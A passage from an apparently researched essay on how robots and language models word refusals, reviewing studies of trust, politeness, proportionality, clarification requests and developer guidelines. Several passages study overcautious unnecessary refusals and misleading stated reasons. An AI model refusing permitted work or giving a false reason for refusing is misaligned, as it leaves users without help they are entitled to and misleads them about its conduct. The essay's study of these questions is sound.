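The starting value τ₀ is 0.5, c₁ and c₂ depend on the persona, and the program keeps the result between 0 and 1. According to Kuzmenko and Shvai, low trust or a bad mood raises the threshold and so makes refusal more likely. But under the simplest rule they test, the machine refuses when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold, so a higher threshold makes refusal less likely.

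Suppose c₁ and c₂ are both 0.2. A contented user with trust and valence of 0.9 gives a threshold of 0.54. An unhappy user with trust of 0.2 and valence of 0.4 gives 0.78. If a command has an estimated risk of 0.6, the robot refuses the contented user and obeys the unhappy one, the opposite of the behavior described in the text. Either the description or a sign in the formula seems to be wrong. The results do not show which, because the rule with the fixed threshold and a similar one with the changing threshold produced almost the same number of refusals, 10.6 and 10.7 per episode. The error would matter for the scores for whether refusals were justified, because these compare the true risk with the threshold. It would matter less for the rate of harm, which is counted directly in the simulation.

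### What the robots learned

The robots learn from a reward. They gain points for making progress on the task, explaining a refusal, using an empathic or constructive style, proposing an alternative, and refusing a command that is actually risky. They lose points for causing harm, attracting blame, each refusal, each request for clarification, and letting trust fall below about 0.6 or rise above about 0.8. The upper limit is meant to discourage overtrust. Safety has the largest weight, followed by the task and then the social terms.

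Kuzmenko and Shvai compare four versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy through small updates. Plain PPO uses only the reward. PPO-LSTM adds a memory of earlier steps. Masked PPO removes unsafe options, such as complying when the risk is high, before the robot chooses. Lagrangian PPO sets a limit on violations and adjusts the penalty for them during training.

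The table gives results for the four personas used in training, then for stress tests that introduce three new personas and changes such as noisier risk estimates. "Harmful compliance" is the percentage of risky commands that the robot obeyed and that then caused harm.

| Method | Harmful compliance: training / stress | Refusals per episode: training / stress | Trust: training / stress |
|---|---|---|---|
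| Plain PPO | 1.7 / 9.9 | 14.2 / 27.9 | 0.94 / 0.46 |
| PPO-LSTM | 1.9 / 11.4 | 16.6 / 25.5 | 0.97 / 0.56 |
| Masked PPO | 1.3 / 8.3 | 15.6 / 31.2 | 0.99 / 0.58 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 1.5 / 8.9 | 16.9 / 30.1 | 0.97 / 0.46 |

According to the paper's abstract, masking eliminates unsafe compliance, but these figures show only a modest reduction. One likely reason is that a mask cannot block a risky command if the robot's estimate makes it look safe. The measure leaves out risky commands that the robots obeyed without causing harm, so they took more risks than the percentages show. Under stress, Masked PPO caused the least harm but also refused most often.

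Trust was outside the intended range for every method, above it with the training personas and below it under stress. Kuzmenko and Shvai treat higher trust as better when they report results, although their reward penalises trust above about 0.8.

Greater caution prevented more harm but led to more unnecessary refusals. A robot that always complied caused harm with 70.2 per cent of risky commands. The fixed-threshold rule reduced this to 25.8 per cent, and 91 per cent of its refusals were justified. A robot trained with PPO reduced it to 0.5 per cent, but only 78 per cent of its 19.2 refusals per episode were justified. It therefore made about four unnecessary refusals per episode, compared with about one under the fixed-threshold rule.

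Besides obeying or refusing, the robot could ask for clarification or offer an alternative. When Kuzmenko and Shvai removed these two options from plain PPO, harmful compliance with the training personas rose from 1.7 to 5.0 per cent. The F1 score, which combines how often the robot's refusals were justified with how often it refused when it should have, fell from 0.81 to 0.46. Hiding the user's mood raised harmful compliance to 3.1 per cent. Harmful compliance was slightly lower without the trust penalty.

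### Real people and simulated users

The simulated users' reactions come partly from a survey of 54 people, mostly from Ukraine, whose average age was 22. Each read ten short stories in which someone tells a robot to do something clearly risky, such as carry a crate heavier than it can safely lift. The robot complied, refused empathically, or refused constructively by offering, for instance, to fetch a trolley. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 2.84 for compliance, 6.11 for empathic refusals and 6.20 for constructive ones. People rated constructive refusals as the safest and empathic ones as the most empathic.

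This is good evidence that these participants preferred a polite, reasoned refusal to dangerous obedience. It is weak evidence of which style earns more trust, because the two averages differ by only 0.09. The survey left out a plain refusal, a neutral explanation, a request for clarification and an alternative without a refusal, so the simulated reactions to those four actions are largely assumptions. Every command was risky, so participants never rated a robot that refused a harmless one. The survey therefore cannot show how much trust a robot loses by refusing too often, which is half of what the simulation is supposed to measure.

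The finding that explanations help sustain trust follows partly from the simulation's formula for trust, which adds a fixed amount whenever the robot explains a refusal, regardless of the explanation's content. A real user might notice that the explanation was false, or resent hearing it for the tenth time. She might also lie to the robot, do the dangerous job herself or switch the robot off, which the simulated users can't do. The simulation also doesn't separately represent a person like Bob, who is affected by the command but takes no part in the conversation. A robot could do well in the simulation by learning to avoid risk and keep its user's trust, without learning that a backpack belongs to someone else.

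## What a refusal should say

The robot Pepper has a moral reason to refuse to fetch Bob's backpack, and its arms are also too weak to do it. It could give either reason, both or neither, and Alice will draw conclusions from what it says and what it leaves out.

### Choosing between two true reasons

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how people draw such conclusions. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating with them by giving as much information as they need, staying relevant, and being brief. Alice may therefore assume that a reason Pepper leaves out does not exist, or that Pepper added a second reason because the first was not enough. Even the bare reply "I cannot do that" may mislead her, because "cannot" can suggest a mechanical problem.

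Hanson and colleagues tested which reply people prefer. They made nine videos in which someone asks Nao, a small humanoid robot, to push a cup onto a sleeping person called Gabbie, drop it on her or throw it at her. These actions are increasingly difficult for the robot. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee, so the requests also differ in how wrong they are. Each of 97 participants watched three of the videos and chose the best of four possible replies to each request. The table shows their 291 choices.

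| Reason in the preferred reply | Empty cup | Water | Hot coffee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral only | 42 | 42 | 48 | 132 |
| Moral and incapacity | 42 | 42 | 42 | 126 |
| Incapacity only | 5 | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| None | 8 | 7 | 5 | 20 |

About 89 per cent of the choices included the moral reason. Neither the contents of the cup nor the difficulty of the task made a difference to which reply people preferred. The researchers had four competing hypotheses:

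- People always want both reasons. This has partial support, since 43 per cent of the choices were for both.
- People want only the reason that matters more in the particular case. The results contradict this, because preferences did not depend on the severity of either problem.
- People always want the moral reason, but want to hear about incapacity only when it is severe. The first half has strong support. The second half has none, because people asked for the incapacity about as often when the robot had a 10 per cent chance of failing as when it was certain to fail.
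- People always want to hear about incapacity, and want the moral reason only when the wrong is severe. The results contradict this too.

Hanson and colleagues recommend that robots always give the moral reason and only sometimes mention that they are unable to do what was asked, but the experiment does not show when they should mention it. Participants who wanted only the moral reason said that the robot's throwing ability should not decide whether it throws liquid on people. Those who wanted both reasons said that users should know what the robot can do, or that hearing both would make the requester less likely to ask again.

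The experiment may also underestimate the value of mentioning incapacity. Participants had already read that pushing was "somewhat challenging" for the robot and throwing "nearly impossible", so they learned nothing new from the longer reply. Alice, however, may not know the limits of Pepper's motors. Pepper could give her the moral reason now and mention those limits when she asks it to carry something harmless, unless someone is likely to rely on its strength before then.

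Even the requests with an empty cup had an average wrongness rating of 4.7 out of 7, so the results may not apply to requests that are only slightly improper or that many people would consider acceptable.

### Face threat and proportionality

The wording of the moral reason matters too. In Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory, "face" is the public image that people want to maintain. Positive face is the wish to have others approve of one's character and desires, and negative face is the wish to act freely and without imposition. A remark that damages either is face-threatening. Pepper's refusal threatens Alice's positive face by disapproving of her plan, and her negative face by obstructing it.

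Indirect wording does not always reduce the threat. Briggs, in *Blame, What is it Good For?*, discusses a delivery robot that needs a colleague's help. Saying "This package has not been delivered to Building 23 yet" leaves the colleague freer than an order would, so it should protect his negative face. But in a study by Gupta and colleagues, listeners found requests of this form even less polite than direct orders, perhaps because they sound like complaints. A robot's indirect request may therefore convey unintended blame.

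Proportionality means that the harshness of a reply should match the strength of the violation. A harsh reply to a small wrong may damage the working relationship, and a mild reply to a serious one may suggest that it hardly matters. Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality for Robotic Norm Violation*, express this as a sum of moral and social utility:

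U(A) = U_moral(A) + U_social(A)

U_moral(A) = Σ (|S_a − S_i| − |S_a − S_c| − β|S_a − S_c|)

U_social(A) = −Σ (I_i × F)

Both sums include everyone who hears the reply A, including the person who made the request. The terms are:

- S_a is how severe the violation actually is.
- S_i is how severe listener i thought it was before the reply.
- S_c is how severe the reply makes it sound.
- β is an extra penalty for dishonesty, which might be higher for a teaching robot than for a tour guide.
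- I_i is how much the requester's image in front of listener i matters to her.
- F is how much the reply threatens her face.

Wen and Williams give no numerical example, so these numbers are invented. Suppose that helping Alice break into the laptop has a severity of 8 out of 10. Alice thinks it is 2, and her colleague Carol, who is listening, thinks it is 6. Let β be 0.5, and let Alice's image have a weight of 0.5 in her own eyes and 1 in Carol's.

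| Reply | S_c | F | Moral utility | Social utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd rather not." | 3 | 1 | −7 | −1.5 | −8.5 |
| "Bob hasn't agreed, and getting into his laptop would be wrong." | 8 | 3 | 8 | −4.5 | 3.5 |
| "Only a thief would ask for that." | 10 | 6 | 2 | −9 | −7 |

The reply about Bob has a moral utility of 6 for correcting Alice and 2 for correcting Carol, with no deduction because it conveys the right severity. Its social utility is −(0.5 × 3 + 1 × 3) = −4.5. This reply has the highest total, so Pepper would choose it.

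The formula is flawed because the term |S_a − S_i| is the same for every reply, so it cancels out when the robot compares them. Pepper would choose the same words whether Alice thought the break-in was harmless or already knew it was seriously wrong. Her beliefs could matter only if Pepper were also deciding whether to speak at all.

The formula can also favour playing down a wrong in front of important people. If Carol were Alice's manager and Alice's image in front of her counted for 8, "I'd rather not" would score −15.5 and the reply about Bob −17.5. Pepper would choose the vague "I'd rather not", although it understates the severity by 5 points.

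Wen and Williams call their model naive for other reasons. It treats all listeners alike, although correcting Alice may matter more than correcting a bystander, and a victim may not want a robot to speak for him. It also increases face threat in proportion to audience size, although losing face in front of 12 people instead of 2 is probably a bigger change than losing it in front of 112 instead of 102. And it counts all face threat as harmful, although some embarrassment may comfort the victim or help people learn. But if the model counted embarrassment as a benefit, a robot might look for chances to shame people in public. Wen and Williams also worry that robots that call out violations could become tools of surveillance.

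### Experiments on tone

Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, tested proportionality with 58 people. In their videos, a Pepper robot teaches two students to play Battleship, and one leaves the room. The other asks the robot for a hint about how to win, or asks it to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot either replies with a gentle question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or rebukes the student by calling the request wrong.

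People thought the rebuke was much too harsh for the hint and the question was about right. For the wallet, they thought the rebuke was about right and the question was not harsh enough, though the evidence for both judgments was weak. The robot became clearly less likeable only when it rebuked the student for wanting a hint. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that a robot should err on the side of gentleness. The main risk is that a gentle reply could make a request seem less wrong. The results give some reassurance about this, because the choice of reply did not affect how wrong people thought the requests were. However, neither reply suggested that the robot might comply.

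The gentle reply was indirect as well as polite, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. *What a Thing to Say!* (Mott, Fanganello and Williams, 2024) compared four styles of refusal. Each of the 31 participants played someone working with a colleague, Sam, and a robot. While Sam was away, they asked the robot to give them Sam's payment code, help them cheat on the task, agree that Sam was unqualified, or play a harmless prank on him. Every participant heard all four styles in response to each request and rated them from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings.

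| Style | What the robot said | Harshness | Effectiveness | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | The request is "absolutely wrong" and "unacceptable" | 4.95 | 5.32 | 5.11 |
| Familiar | "Hey friend", followed by a teasing question | 3.27 | 4.12 | 4.62 |
| Formal | An apology and a reminder that "we don't ask such things" | 2.19 | 5.00 | 5.85 |
| Vague | "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say." | 2.93 | 3.65 | 4.62 |

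People rated the formal reply as the most polite and the most appropriate, though they also rated it as more polite than the requests deserved. The blunt reply came closest to matching how wrong the requests were. People may therefore prefer a robot to be somewhat gentler than a strictly proportionate reply would be.

Mott and colleagues recommend "bounded proportionality", in which a robot varies its harshness but always uses direct language. The robot would be blunt about violations with material consequences, such as stealing a payment code, and formal about social ones, such as insulting Sam. The case for bluntness is not very strong. For the payment code, the blunt reply scored higher than the formal one for effectiveness (5.78 to 5.32) but almost the same for appropriateness (5.77 to 5.87). The familiar and vague replies also contain no clear refusal, so their low ratings may have little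 to do with indirectness.

These studies measure what people like, which is not always a good guide to what a robot should say. Hanson and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that a robot may reinforce sexist stereotypes if it follows people's expectations about polite refusals too closely.

### Norms, roles and blame

Pepper can base a moral reason on a norm, as in "Taking Bob's backpack would violate his property rights", or on its role, as in "I would not be a good assistant if I did that". The role-based approach draws on Confucian ethics, which emphasises the duties that come with relationships. Wen, Han and Williams argue in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend* that robots should combine the two.

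*Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms* (Wen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments, with 316 people in total, that compared these approaches. It suggests that role-based language may work better if people have a chance to reflect on ethical principles, and that practising moral behaviour afterwards may help them grow into their roles. A teaching robot could provide chances for both reflection and practice, but Alice only wants a computer. If Pepper mentioned Bob's consent, she would also learn what had to change before it could help, which she wouldn't learn from a remark about good assistants.

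Pepper must also decide how much of the blame to express. Briggs and colleagues point out that Alice violates a norm just by asking a robot to do something wrong, so Pepper could criticise the errand or criticise Alice for requesting it. Alice may deserve criticism, because she has announced her plan. But in general, a robot may be wrong about what the person knew or intended, and people may not accept that it has the standing to rebuke them. Criticising the errand is safer because the criticism can still be correct if the person made an honest mistake. For example, if someone picks out Bob's backpack believing it is her own, the robot should tell her whose it is without calling her a thief.

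Justifications seem to affect trust more than causal explanations do. "My records show no consent from the owner" explains Pepper's refusal, while "Bob should decide who uses his things" helps justify it. According to Hanson and colleagues, Malle and Phillips (2023) found that justifications based on moral principles preserved trust in a robot and reduced blame, but correct causal explanations did not. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 participants. Justifications reduced disapproval and restored trust more than explanations did, even among people who disagreed with what the robot had done. These people still blamed the robot for the action but credited it with being able to make trustworthy decisions in general.

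Malle and Phillips's study is good evidence that people want to hear which values a robot acted on. But it looked at moral dilemmas, where acting and not acting may both violate a norm, so a justification may have a larger or smaller effect in an ordinary refusal. A convincing justification could also lead people to trust a robot that decides badly or whose stated reason is not the real one.

### Questions that imply willingness

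A robot can give the wrong impression before it refuses a command. Suppose two backpacks are on the floor and Alice tells a Pepper robot, "Steal the backpack." If the robot asks which one she means, she may reasonably infer that it is willing to steal at least one of them. By Grice's principle, a cooperative speaker would not ask for information that made no difference.

Robots make this mistake because many dialogue systems ask for clarification as soon as a phrase is ambiguous, before any moral reasoning takes place. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, changed the order. Their program simulates each possible meaning of the command and checks whether it is permissible and feasible. What it does next depends on how many meanings pass:

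- If none pass, the robot explains what is wrong with each of them.
- If one passes, the robot announces that it assumes the person meant that one, and starts work.
- If several pass, the robot asks the person to choose among those and leaves out the rest.

For example, a robot that must not touch a fragile vase is told "Get the vase" while a plastic vase is also in view. It says that it will get the plastic one and that getting the fragile one is forbidden. The robot may be wrong about which vase the speaker meant, but that mistake cannot lead it to do something it has identified as forbidden. The program becomes impractical for a command such as "Take the thing to the place", which could have thousands of meanings.

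To test the program, Jackson and Williams showed 80 people a video in which an office worker tells a Pepper robot to steal the cash box. For half of them, the robot asked whether he meant the green box or the red one. For the others, it replied that it could not steal either one because stealing was forbidden. People who heard the question were more likely to think the robot considered the theft permissible. They also rated the theft as more permissible themselves, though the evidence for this was weaker. Because there was no group that heard no reply, the experiment cannot show whether the question weakened the norm against stealing or the refusal strengthened it.

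A robot can still ask a question, but only if the answer could change its verdict. If Pepper asks "Has Bob said you can have it?", the question implies that Pepper might fetch the backpack, which is true because Bob's consent could make the errand permissible.

### What developers tell language models

Briggs and colleagues warned in 2021 against leaving the wording of refusals to purely neural text generators, because such systems do not explicitly model how people will interpret a reply. Language models now routinely write refusals, and their developers try to influence the wording through training and written guidelines.

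The first version of OpenAI's guidelines, the Model Spec, from May 2024, advised models to keep refusals to about a sentence, not to preach, and not to assume that the user had bad intentions. Versions from 2025 put more emphasis on helping with any acceptable part of the request. They also require the model to make clear that it is not fully complying, but it need not say why.

In the January 2026 version of its constitution, which contains its guidelines for its model Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to be open about declining and not to present a deliberately weakened answer as its best. Claude does not always have to give its reasons, but it should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look for help elsewhere. The document also lists unrequested moralising among the faults of an overcautious assistant.

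The companies revise these documents, so the details may change. In these versions, both companies agree that a model may withhold its reason for refusing but must not hide that it is refusing. This requirement is weaker than the full justification that Slavkovik and colleagues want, and it differs from Hanson and colleagues' advice always to give the moral reason. Part of the difference may come from the setting. A robot that says nothing about a theft may seem to bystanders to approve of it, while most conversations with a language model have no audience.

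Studies of language models suggest that users dislike bare refusals. In 2024, Joel Wester and colleagues compared several styles of refusal and found that people rated brief, unexplained refusals as more frustrating and less useful than the others. Participants generally liked replies that directed them to something else the model could do. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Mingqian Zheng and colleagues asked 480 people to judge replies to potentially harmful questions. Giving general information without the dangerous details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

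These results are clearer evidence for offering an alternative than for giving a reason. People may like a partial answer simply because it contains more of what they asked for. Their ratings also do not show whether the partial answer was safe or whether the model should have refused. In Alice's case, the machine could offer to bring her own computer, which would help her without involving Bob.

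### Reasons for withholding the reason

Giving a reason for a refusal can help someone get around it. Once Alice knows that Bob's consent matters, she may claim to have it, though Pepper could check with Bob. A language model usually has no one to check with, and a user can reword a request many times, so there is a stronger case for keeping the model's explanation vague about exactly what triggered the refusal. The model can still name the general concern, such as privacy, without explaining which details would have changed its answer.

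The reason may also contain information that the user should not have. Suppose Bob has told Pepper that his laptop holds his medical records. "Bob's laptop is private" is enough to justify the refusal, and mentioning the records would violate the privacy that the refusal is meant to protect. A business may likewise want to keep its legitimate instructions to a language model confidential. The model can decline to reveal them without denying that they exist.

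Another argument for giving no reason is that people do not want a lecture. The studies of tone support this only in part, because a reason can be short and need not criticise anyone. "I can't help with that because Bob hasn't agreed" is hardly longer than "I can't help with that", and it is much less of a lecture than a paragraph about the importance of privacy. In Hanson and colleagues' experiment, participants chose the reply with no reason only 7 per cent of the time.

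Even when a refusal is correct, the user cannot tell whether the machine has misunderstood her unless it gives a reason. If Pepper refuses to bring Alice her own backpack because it has misidentified the bag as Bob's, "I cannot do that" doesn't tell her what to correct. The mistake could be dangerous if her inhaler is inside. The case for giving at least a general reason is therefore strongest when the machine may be wrong about the facts and the user can correct it.

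Withholding a reason is also different from giving a misleading one. If Pepper refused because of Bob, mentioning only its weak motors would be true, polite and unlikely to start an argument, but it would mislead Alice about why Pepper refused. If Pepper has a good reason to withhold its moral objection, it would be more honest to say that it won't fetch the backpack and prefers not to explain.
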